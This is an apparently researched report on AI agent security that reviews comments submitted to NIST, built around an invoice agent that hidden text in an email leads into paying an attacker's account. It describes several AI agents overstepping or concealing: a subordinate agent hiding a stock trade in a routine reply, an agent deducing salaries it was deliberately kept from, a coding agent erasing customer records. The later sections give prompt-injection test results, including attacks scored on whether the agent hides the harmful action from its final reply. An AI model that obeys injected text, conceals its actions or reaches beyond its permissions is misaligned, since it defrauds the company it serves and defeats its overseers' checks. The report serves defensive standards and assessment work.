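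AWS argues that a language model cannot serve as an enforcement mechanism because it is a probabilistic reasoning engine. It therefore wants a "security box" around the agent to control which tools the agent can use, what it can do with them and what data it can reach. AWS says its own gateway can inspect the individual values in a request to a tool, a feature the invoice company would need to check account numbers. Anthropic notes that an agent that makes payments "does not necessarily need to pay arbitrary recipients", but adds that the protocols that connect agents to tools support such narrow permissions unevenly.

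Anthropic's evidence has some extra weight because the company sells models yet tells NIST that no model will ever be perfectly robust. It divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools, the harness (the software that runs the agent's loop) and the execution environment, which sets the outer limits on what the agent can reach. Anthropic says most security testing concentrates on the model, although the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure does. The argument is sound, but it also moves much of the responsibility from the company that makes the model to the company that deploys it.

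Commenters disagree about whether another AI model can help enforce controls on an agent. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by the leading AI developers, wants fixed controls combined with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". AWS expects that specialised agents might eventually replace some fixed rules, because people manage complicated sets of rules badly. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, objects that a supervising model may fall for the same tricks as the model it supervises, whereas a fixed control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". Mallah accepts AI monitors only as a supplement.

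Mallah's position is much more convenient for an auditor, but a fixed rule covers only what its author thought of. In Anthropic's calendar example, the permissions worked exactly as written and the message still got out. A company would do best to use fixed rules for the outcomes it can name, such as payment to a new account, and a second model to watch for the rest.

### Access to tools and records of their use

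The Frontier Model Forum reported "significant gaps" in guidance on how organisations should give agents access to tools. One difficulty is that a tool can change after a company approves it. Anthropic explains that a tool running on someone else's servers may be harmless at first and later return manipulated text, which goes straight into the agent's prompt. A locally installed tool stays at a version the user can inspect.

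Add-ons for agents carry a similar risk. The security firm Koi found 824 harmful or unauthorised add-ons among the roughly 10,700 on ClawHub, an open marketplace for agents, or nearly 8%. Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) cite this count in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which they wrote for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank.

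Mallah proposes that organisations classify every tool before granting access to it, by its function, type of access, how critical its risks are and whether its effects can be reversed. Under this scheme, the invoice agent's purchase-order lookup and its payment tool would need different rules, even if both used the same login. Mallah considers rollback badly underdeveloped and doubts that better software alone would fix it, because the outside systems that agents act on are part of the obstacle. Mallah therefore recommends holding outward-facing actions before they take effect and requiring a person to authorise irreversible ones.

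Wallsten and Oh Lam report that CSET, the monitoring company Splunk and the non-profit Partnership on AI all called the standards for logging agents' behaviour underdeveloped. Siskind and colleagues trace part of the problem to SP 800-53, which assumes that an organisation can attribute each action to a specific actor. Attribution becomes difficult when agents create other agents.

Mallah wants a log of the whole sequence that reveals any tampering and includes how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it considered and every tool call it made. Mallah says consumer products mostly lack such logs and calls this "an implementation gap, not a technical barrier". That is fair for tool calls, which ordinary software can record exactly, but less convincing for plans, because the log would contain only what the model wrote about them. The invoice agent, for example, might have written only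 that it was paying a valid invoice.

AWS adds that companies must protect the log from the agent, just as they wouldn't let employees edit their own audit records. An assessor could easily check this by looking at what the agent's login has permission to change. Judging whether a log is complete is harder until there is an agreed list of what it must contain.

### Responsibility among several agents

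Anthropic asks which permissions agent B inherits when agent A hands it a task, and whether B passes on A's credentials if it then calls agent C. Companies in regulated industries are already asking these questions, and Anthropic says the right answer will depend on the system's design. It also expects that agents will trust a report from another agent more than raw text from outside, so an attacker's text would become more trusted as it passed from one agent to the next. This would happen if the invoice company split the work between two agents.

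The difficulty grows when the agents belong to different organisations. According to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, most deployments rely on manually managed access lists and unsigned credentials, with "no clear chain of accountability". The foundation, which maintains login standards, expects such workarounds to fail as agents operate across companies. If the supplier also uses an agent, and that agent sends the customer's agent a wrong account number, each company can blame the other's software.

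Mallah answers that every action should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, and that the agent itself should never be liable. In support, the filing cites Ohio's House Bill 469, then under consideration, which would bar AI systems from legal personhood and place liability on developers, manufacturers and owners. This would rule out the excuse that the agent was responsible, but it would not determine how a court should divide the lost $8,400 among the invoice company, the firm that built its agent and the developer of the model.

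Anthropic thinks the field is too young for anyone to prescribe how agents should work together, and points out that a second agent can improve security by keeping untrusted text away from the first. A legislature could still decide who pays for a loss while engineers keep experimenting with designs.

### Incidents without an attacker

Anthropic's complaint about the phrase "without lawful authority" is part of a wider criticism of NIST's documents. All seven examples in SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guide, begin with "an attacker". NIST's draft guidance on misuse of AI models excludes accidental harm. An early draft of NIST's generative AI profile listed misaligned goals among the risks, but the final version left them out.

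Anthropic gives examples of problems that none of these documents covers. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only those that match both descriptions, and the agent deletes every email that matches either. Another agent, with no access to the personnel system, works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters it is allowed to read. The email example is weak, because a human assistant could make the same mistake and nobody would call it a security incident. The salary example is better, because the company had deliberately kept the agent away from that information and the agent obtained it without breaking a rule.

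Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft told NIST the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. They also report that researchers at Princeton want agents in critical infrastructure to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable. Even at 99.9%, a company with 1,000 invoices a month would mishandle about one a month without being attacked.

NIST has since begun work on this gap, although it attributes the work to a federal directive rather than to the comments. On 14 May it held a workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 people. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, divide the work into two streams. One updates the response to attacks on AI, and the other covers misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on national security and public safety. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the event, IR 8621, which lists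 a revision of SP 800-61 among the next steps. By then, NIST, NSA and CISA had published their definition of an "SI control incident".

An accounts agent that misreads a legitimate invoice and pays it twice could still fall outside both of NIST's streams, because nobody attacked the agent and the loss does not endanger the public.

### Extending the frameworks or adding requirements

The most common request in the digest was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new regime. Wallsten and Oh Lam attribute it to Amazon, Microsoft, CSET, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and several others, who want additions for agents in documents such as SP 800-53, the AI Risk Management Framework and the Cybersecurity Framework. AWS argues that familiar problems, including confused deputies, excessive privileges and compromised suppliers, carry over directly to agents.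 Extending these documents is also practical because organisations already have staff and auditors who know them.

Siskind and colleagues also want to start from existing standards, but they object to what the documents contain. SP 800-160, on engineering secure systems, is written for software that does exactly what its programmers specified. SP 800-218A, on developing generative AI securely, stops before deployment. Siskind and colleagues want NIST to add minimum engineering requirements to this family of standards, covering which actions an agent may take, how it calls tools, how an organisation controls changes to it, and how to contain it when something goes wrong. Federal buyers would then require their suppliers to comply.

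They also asked NIST to prioritize the overlays for agents, which it has not yet drafted, and to publish interim controls for agencies that could not wait.

Siskind and colleagues draw on a method from Idaho National Laboratory called Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering. The engineer begins with the outcomes that must never happen, traces every route to them and redesigns the system to close those routes. For the invoice company, one such outcome is payment to an unverified account. The company could prevent this by using a payment tool that pays only the account on file and has no field for an account number. An assessor could confirm this by reading the tool's specification. Siskind and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for outcomes that someone can define in advance, and they recommend monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

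Mallah also asks for extensions, but more ambitious ones. Organisations would treat an advanced agent as untrusted until someone had verified it. They would also assess groups of agents as a whole, because agents that behave well separately may cause harm together. Vendors would have to list every component of an agent, from the model to third-party tools, in an "AI bill of materials".

The main disagreement is over whether extensions to NIST's frameworks should impose any requirements on organisations. The disagreement over whether to extend or replace the frameworks is smaller than it seems.

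### Voluntary guidance or legal duties

The trade associations mostly want guidance to stay voluntary. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents "without meaningfully improving privacy and security outcomes". Cybersecurity Dive reported that TechNet, another technology association, feared rigid mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knew which were best. Two banking associations asked for voluntary guidance with practical examples that each bank could adapt to its own risks. Anthropic also prefers measurement and information-sharing to mandated designs, although it accepts that regulators might sometimes set expectations about measurement.

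TechNet's objection is reasonable for rules about design, since a rule written in 2026 about how one agent passes credentials to another might be obsolete within a year. It is much weaker for rules about outcomes, such as "Do not pay an account that nobody has confirmed," which would remain sensible whatever model the company used.

TechNet favours standards based on outcomes and cites aviation as the example, because regulators there tied standards to risk instead of imposing uniform designs. But aviation standards are compulsory, so the comparison supports flexible wording but not voluntary compliance. Mallah also cites aviation, for its mandatory incident reports and independent investigations.

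Mallah argues for duties because a company that reports an incident may lose customers, so voluntary reporting leaves gaps in the record that no agency can fill. Mallah wants compulsory but lightweight reporting for agents above a certain capability or scale of deployment, and risk assessments by people with no commercial interest in the product. Depending on where the government set the threshold, the invoice fraud and thousands of other small losses might go uncounted.

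Mallah also proposes that legal authorities confirm that existing rules on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud already make developers and deployers liable for the harm their agents cause. This would need no new law. Mallah considers clear liability the most effective way to spread good practice, because companies adopt controls when failure exposes them to lawsuits.

Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that voluntary and compulsory frameworks differ as sharply as either side suggests. They write that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect" because courts, government buyers and insurers adopt them. If they are right, the trade associations are helping to write what may become requirements for their own members, so they have a good reason to keep the wording loose.

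### The cost to small developers

ACT | The App Association (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software firms, told NIST that its members face persistent structural barriers. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that it warned, more specifically, that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock small developers out. They call the association the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly. This somewhat overlooks Anthropic, which argued at length for open protocols that no gatekeeper controls, and TechNet, which wanted methods of identifying agents that would not exclude newcomers.

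Wallsten and Oh Lam do not currently expect the largest firms to capture the rules, because the filers work at many layers of the industry and none dominates. They worry more that NIST might adopt one company's design for agent identity, which every competitor would then have to build around.

The burden on a small firm would depend on the control. Repeated attack tests by outside specialists could ruin a company of five people, while a payment tool without a field for account numbers might take one programmer a few days. Small firms may even do better under precise requirements than under general advice to match controls to risk, because following general advice takes expertise they often cannot afford. That would weaken the case the App Association made when it joined the larger trade bodies in asking NIST not to be prescriptive.

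## Giving agents their own identity and limited authority

Of the things commenters asked NIST for, a way to identify agents and limit their authority needs the least new invention. Engineers have spent decades working out how one program proves to another what it is, whom it acts for and what it may do, and most of that work applies to agents. Companies often skip setting up a proper identity for an agent because lending it someone's password is much faster.

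### Borrowed logins

According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), the most pressing threat to agents today is that people routinely share their own passwords, access keys and browser sessions with them. Members of the foundation's working group give two examples, both second-hand and without figures. Private equity firms let AI assistants log in to email and document stores as one of the partners while researching acquisitions, and insurers have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

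An agent that uses a partner's login can reach everything the partner can, including deals the agent has no part in. If it follows an instruction hidden in a seller's document and forwards confidential files, the log will name the partner as the sender, and an investigator may never learn that the agent sent them. Sharing logins also weakens the monitoring that protects employees' accounts. Monitoring software learns how each employee normally behaves and flags unusual activity. Once an agent routinely makes thousands of requests a night under an employee's name, a thief who does the same with that account will look normal.

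A service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, solves only part of this. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that is short of time and connects a procurement agent through an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders above the agent's authority and contracts awarded without competition. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. Nobody chose the account's permissions with an agent in mind, and no named person is responsible for what the agent did. If other programs use the same account, the log won't show which program acted.

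### NIST's two projects

NIST has two overlapping projects in this area. The broader one is the AI Agent Standards Initiative of 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides it into three strands:

- **Industry standards.** NIST hosts technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines and works to keep US leadership on agents in international standards bodies.
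- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that stop agents from different makers working together, while the National Science Foundation pays for work on open-source software.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity to people and to each other, and develops security evaluations.

The initiative's stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so it is partly industrial policy. It contains nothing a company could comply with.

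The narrower project belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed it on 5 February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and took comments until 2 April. They want to explore how to tell agents from people, grant agents rights, link each agent to the user it acts for, log its actions, and track where its inputs came from. The result would be a practice guide based on systems NCCoE has built in its laboratories.

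They put several open questions to reviewers, including how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, and how an agent might "convey the intent of its actions". They limit the first stage to agents inside an organisation and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. This stage therefore covers the invoice agent but not a supplier's agent that writes to it.

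*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published two blog posts, a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the renamed project page, still refers to a "potential" project whose draft description is yet to come. The government also needs the result. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

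### What NIST advises so far

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future*, the first of the two posts, argued mainly that companies are repeating old mistakes with new software. Each agent should instead have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

Those credentials should also be short-lived and limited in what they allow. An API key, the fixed code that many online services issue to programs, usually gives anyone who has a copy access to the whole service. NIST notes that people leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs. Newer tokens can carry limits, but most are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from whoever presents them. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which requires the program to also prove that it holds a secret key matching the token, so a thief who copies only the token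 can't use it.

Modern tokens give little protection if nobody limits how long they last. In *Identity and Authorization*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, Kolhe (2026) recalls the breach of Salesloft's Drift product, which compromised more than 700 organisations. Tokens had stayed active for months after the work they were for had ended. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen companies store four-month tokens for agents to use. The foundation thinks most agents' tokens should expire within minutes and wants official guidance to state a maximum. NIST's post doesn't give one. An assessor could fail a company for exceeding a ten-minute limit, but would have to argue about whether a token was "short-lived". On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

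Another common shortcut is to run an agent on an employee's computer under that employee's account. This is convenient for writing software or making slides, but the agent can impersonate the employee and access whatever the employee can. NIST suggests a sandbox, a closed-off area of the machine where the agent can run commands without accessing anything else.

In the post, NIST also warns that an agent which constantly asks for permission will train its user to approve requests just to make them stop. Attackers have long exploited the same reflex by sending employees one login prompt after another until someone accepts. An approval given that way is worse than none, since the record will show that a person took responsibility for something nobody read. NIST mentions one possible remedy, approved "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a set of actions in advance.

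NIST promised that its next post would cover the principles behind durable designs. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three colleagues, followed on 27 October 2026.

### One payment, step by step

The standards on NCCoE's list fit together fairly well, and an honest payment by the invoice agent shows how. Three of them matter most:

- **SPIFFE** is a system for giving programs identities that other programs can verify.
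- **OAuth 2.0** lets one program act on someone's behalf without having that person's password. People use it when they allow a new app to read their calendar.
- **The Model Context Protocol (MCP)** is a common way of connecting models to tools, and it relies on OAuth for permissions.

Suppose a genuine invoice for $8,400 arrives, and the accounts manager has authorised the agent to handle invoices. The payment could then go as follows:

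1. *The agent proves its identity.* The agent's software starts without a password. SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, checks facts about it that are hard to fake, such as which software package it came from and which system account is running it. If these match a record that an administrator made earlier, SPIRE gives the agent a short-lived certificate with its name.
2. *The agent asks for a token.* It contacts the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens according to rules the company has set. The agent presents its certificate along with evidence that the manager has delegated this work. OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, covers this trade of two credentials for a new one.
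3. *The server issues the token.* It checks that this agent may act for this manager and that the payment is within the rules. It then signs a small block of data, so that any later alteration would be obvious.
4. *The payment service checks the token.* It verifies the signature, the expiry time and the agent's secret key. It then compares the requested action, amount and payee with those in the token and refuses the payment if any of them differs.
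5. *The payment service records the action.* The log entry gives the manager, the agent, the payee, the amount and the token's serial number. The agent has no access to the log.
6. *The server revokes the token.* The agent has to request a new one for the next invoice.

The token might contain these fields, with the standard name of each on the left:

| Field | Value for this payment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
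| iss | The company's authorisation server | Shows who issued the token |
| sub | The accounts manager | The person on whose behalf the agent acts |
| act | The invoice agent | The program that is acting |
| aud | The payment service | The only service that should accept the token |
| scope | Pay invoices | The kind of action allowed |
| authorization_details | $8,400, to the supplier's account on file | The exact payment allowed |
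| cnf | A fingerprint of the agent's secret key | Makes a stolen copy useless without the key |
| exp | Five minutes after issue | When the token stops working |
| jti | A unique serial number | Lets the company trace or cancel this token |

The "sub" and "act" fields together solve the problem of borrowed logins, because the log now records the manager and the agent acting for the manager separately. The "authorization_details" field comes from Rich Authorization Requests, a later extension to OAuth. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for a payment because they are only labels, such as "pay invoices".

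Revoking a token may not stop its use immediately, because many services verify its signature without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. These services would accept a revoked token until it expired, which is one reason for the five-minute limit. For payments, the service should also record each token's serial number and refuse to accept it twice.

The manager's delegation in step 2 is also a weak point. The agent may work at night, when nobody can sign in, so the delegation has to last for days or weeks. Anyone who stole it could request new tokens at will. Keeping the delegation on the authorisation server would be safer, because the agent could use it but not copy it.

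MCP adds some rules for the connection between the agent and the payment tool. Under the protocol's November 2025 version, a tool server that uses MCP's authorisation rules must reject any token issued for a different service and must not pass the agent's token on to another service. A dishonest currency converter therefore could not use the agent's token at the bank. However, authorisation is optional in that version, and tools on the user's machine normally take their credentials from their environment, often from a settings file of the kind NIST criticises.

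### The amount and the payee

The invoice company in the running example already limits payments to $10,000. It could put that limit in a token, with a five-minute life and a signature, and still lose the $8,400. A token limited to approved payees would have prevented the theft. The two behave differently in only one of these cases:

| Payment the agent requests | Token limited to $10,000 | Token limited to $10,000 and approved payees |
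|---|---|---|
| $8,400 to the supplier's account on file | Paid | Paid |
| $8,400 to the account in the hidden text | Paid | Refused |
| $12,000 to the supplier's account on file | Refused | Refused |
| A second $8,400 to the account on file, for the same order | Paid | Paid |

The second token works only if the payee's account number comes from somewhere other than the email. When a person pays through an app, OAuth's payment extension lets the bank show them the amount and the account before they agree. Here the agent fills in the request with the account number that the deceived model took from the white text, and no person checks it. If the authorisation server approves whatever the agent requests, it will issue a valid token for the attacker's account, and the payment service will find that the details match. So the server has to take only the supplier's name from the request and look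 up the account number itself.

Attackers would then target the supplier file. Bradshaw's procurement agent could change bank details, and an agent with that permission could be tricked into adding an attacker to the approved list one day and paying them the next. The company should therefore let its invoice agent read the file but not change it, and send changes through a clerk who phones the supplier to confirm them.

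An assessor could test the payee check by requesting a token for an account that isn't on file. The company could choose between these two tokens under IA-9, the SP 800-53 control on identifying services.

### A second agent

If the company splits the work between two agents, the reading agent passes the supplier, order number and amount to the payment agent, which requests a token. The token should show that the payment agent is acting at the reading agent's request, on behalf of the manager.

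Token exchange can record this by nesting one "act" field inside another, with the payment agent first and the reading agent behind it. But RFC 8693 treats the earlier agents as information only, and a service must base its decision only on the person and the current agent. An investigator could read the chain afterwards, but a payment service that follows the standard could not use it to refuse a request that began with an untrusted agent.

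The record also depends on everyone taking part. If the payment agent uses its own permanent credentials, the chain starts again with that agent. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent and on to an outside service. That service may see only that "Agent D" made the request, and not who the person was or which agents were in between.

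Authority should also shrink each time one agent hands work to another. The reading agent does not need permission to make payments, and the payment agent only needs permission to pay one invoice. In basic token exchange, the authorisation server's rules determine whether this happens, so a careless administrator could let the second agent receive more authority than the first had. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry the original context along the chain and narrow permissions at each step.

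Knowing an agent's name in the chain may also not be enough to predict its behavior. The OpenID Foundation points out that two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently if their instructions differ, and that no standard credential expresses this difference.

Even a perfect chain would record only how authority was delegated. No field in the token shows that the account number came from an attacker's email. Kolhe mentions a case disclosed by the research group Unit 42, in which a subordinate agent hid a stock trade inside a routine reply. Every agent in such a conversation could have a valid identity. Booth and colleagues also propose tracking data, and this may be the most valuable part of their proposal, since the other four areas largely apply existing methods.

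Checking an agent's authority is even harder when the agents belong to different companies. A supplier's agent would present a token from the supplier's own authorisation server, and the invoice company would have to decide whether to trust it. Companies need a better way to do this than today's manually managed lists. The OpenID Foundation recommends signed directories that let each company check the other's credentials automatically. It gives OpenID Federation as an example, though it has an interest in promoting this standard because it is its own.

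Some researchers think the existing standards are the wrong starting point. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls OAuth and similar protocols "fundamentally inadequate" for large groups of interacting agents, because their designers had people and unchanging machines in mind. That judgment seems too strong for a single company with two agents and one authorisation server, because the walk-through above would work with products already on sale. It is fairer for agents that exist for only a few seconds and interact with parties they have not dealt with before. South (2025), who edited a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, likewise distinguishes the tools that can secure today's agents from unsolved questions about delegated authority among highly autonomous ones.

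Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company that commented on the NCCoE paper, proposes attaching an agent's identity and permitted capabilities to the closed environment in which it runs. It argues that this avoids the friction of asking for permission at every interaction. For invoices that friction is small, because two programs can exchange a token in well under a second without the manager seeing it. Permissions attached to the environment would also last as long as the environment does, so the company paying the invoices would still need a narrower permission for each payment.

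### What a valid permission leaves open

One reader of NIST's August post objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another wrote that an agent may be authorised at the start and then change tools, hand work to a second agent or find a different path to the goal, with every step still permitted. Both are right, but the second problem is easier to address because a company can require a new token for each consequential step instead of one at the start.

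A payment service compares the values in a request with those in a token. But whether the payment is a good idea depends on other facts, such as whether the goods arrived, whether the price is the one agreed and whether the company paid the same invoice last week. In the last row of the table above, both tokens allow the duplicate payment.

Some of these facts, such as the order number, can become fields in the token. The payment service could then refuse to pay any order twice or to pay before the warehouse has recorded a delivery. Each addition replaces a judgement with a comparison that ordinary code can make. This works unusually well for invoices, because finance departments already keep the necessary records. It works badly for an agent that answers complaints or tidies a database, because nobody can list the right actions beforehand. Kolhe cites a coding agent from the company Replit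 that erased 1,206 customer records in seconds. A rule could have forbidden all deletions in that database, but an agent whose job includes removing old records needs to delete some of them, and a token cannot show which ones its user wants to keep.

Booth and colleagues' question about intent suggests filling this gap by having the agent state its purpose. A purpose in the log would help an investigator spot an agent whose actions didn't match its account of them. But it would be a poor basis for granting permission, because a deceived model would give an innocent purpose for a fraudulent payment.

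## Can an auditor test whether an agent resists attack?

If a customer's contract requires the invoice company's agent to "resist injected instructions", an assessor following SP 800-53A would have to mark that requirement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". No model is known to resist every injection, so the assessor would need a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks and a way to measure the actual rate that gives another assessor about the same result. Several teams have published attack success rates, but these depend at least as much on who attacked the model and how often as on the model itself.

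### The same model at 11% and at 81%

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, reports an early official measurement. CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from ETH Zurich with simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. In each test, the agent reads something containing hostile instructions while doing an ordinary task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

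The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks against this model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on held-back office tasks, so they could not tune an attack to the tasks it would face. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including banking, although the teams had not designed them for those settings.

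Both measurements used the same model. An assessor who ran only the public attacks would have reported 11%. Although that figure was accurate for an attacker who copies old attacks, it was badly wrong for one who writes new ones.

CAISI also warns against relying on averages. The average success rate was 57% across five of the attackers' tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The agent often ran a malicious script but seldom carried out the theft. The invoice company's customer cares about only one task, paying a stranger's account, and an average that includes emails and scripts is a poor guide to how often that would happen.

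### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the next large test, an open competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK institute, CAISI and several model developers. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or part of a web page. The attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

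Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparative tests to people choosing a model for an agent.

Before putting one of these rates in a contract, an assessor would have to decide what to divide by. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, including those that a participant looked at but never submitted for judging, which gives 3.2% for the whole competition. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead gives 12.8%.

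The rates are also lower because an attack counts as successful only if the agent conceals the harmful action. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action between 1% and 3% of the time, but their final reply often revealed it. Revealing it does little to help a company whose agent has just paid a fraudster, because the money is already gone.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But the rates are averages over everyone who entered, and a few skilled participants contributed a large share of the successes, so an attacker with that much skill could well succeed more often than the average.

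The competition also excluded attackers who send follow-up messages. VentureBeat, a technology news site, cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo. In that test, the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts by the user to talk a model out of its rules) rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the conversation ran over several turns. Jailbreaks differ from injected emails, but an attacker can also send several emails.

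An assessor with a small budget would learn more from a few dozen attacks that have beaten a strong model than from thousands that have beaten only weak ones. Gray Swan reran a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten only weak models seldom worked on strong ones.

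### Current models

Those models are now a generation or more old. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also opened a three-week bug bounty on production agents, which tests the surrounding software along with the model.

Gray Swan turns the attacks it collects into a benchmark, and the lowest attack success rates on it are now very low. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to the invoice agent, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and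 53%.

This is real progress, but the choice of models makes the scores look better. Anthropic reports the benchmark only for models that the competitions had not targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. The comparison is fairer as a result, but the low rates are for models that contestants had not yet tried to break.

Anthropic also published results from Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts in each scenario against the newer ones. The table shows its results alongside those from the fixed benchmark.

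| Model | Fixed benchmark: success within 15 attempts | Shade: successful attempts | Shade: scenarios broken, of 40 | The same with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 | 11 |

Of the three models, Fable 5.1 is the safest on the fixed benchmark, but Opus 5 is the safest against Shade. On the benchmark's coding scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts only 0.3% of the time, while Shade succeeded in more than 9% of its single attempts. The added safeguards, which scan the output of the agent's tools for text that looks like an instruction, helped a good deal but left 18 scenarios vulnerable.

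Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive. A real attacker rarely gets to practise on the exact scenario, and 200 hostile emails to one company would probably attract attention. An assessor could reasonably prefer either test. If a contract required only that the agent "resists injected instructions", whichever side hired the assessor could choose the test.

### How many attempts, and how many clean trials

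An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still have a high chance of succeeding eventually. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, it takes 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63%, and about 690 for an even chance. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker can spread them over hundreds of companies so that no single company notices.

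The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance. Published results allow a check:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI's five tasks) | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Rounding in the published rates explains some of the differences, especially in the last row, but the formula's prediction is too high every time. This is probably because the average combines easy and hard scenarios. If half of all scenarios are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 20% of the time, the average is 10%, and the formula predicts a 93% chance of success within 25 attempts. The true figure is about 50%, because repetition doesn't help in the immune half. An attacker who repeats the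 same trick therefore does worse than the formula predicts, although one who finds out which half is vulnerable does much better.

An assessor can use the same reasoning to work out how many trials to run. Suppose the contract sets a maximum rate of 0.1% and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the agent is below it. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the probability that no attack succeeds in n trials would be 0.999^n. That probability falls below 5% at 2,995 trials, so the assessor needs that many without a successful attack. Dividing 3 by the maximum rate gives approximately the same number.

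When no attack succeeds in a smaller test, the result proves much less than it seems to. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. By the same calculation, that result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a study of 46 models, ran at least 150 trials of each model under each condition and gives an upper limit of 2.5% on the failure rate of a model that never failed in those trials.

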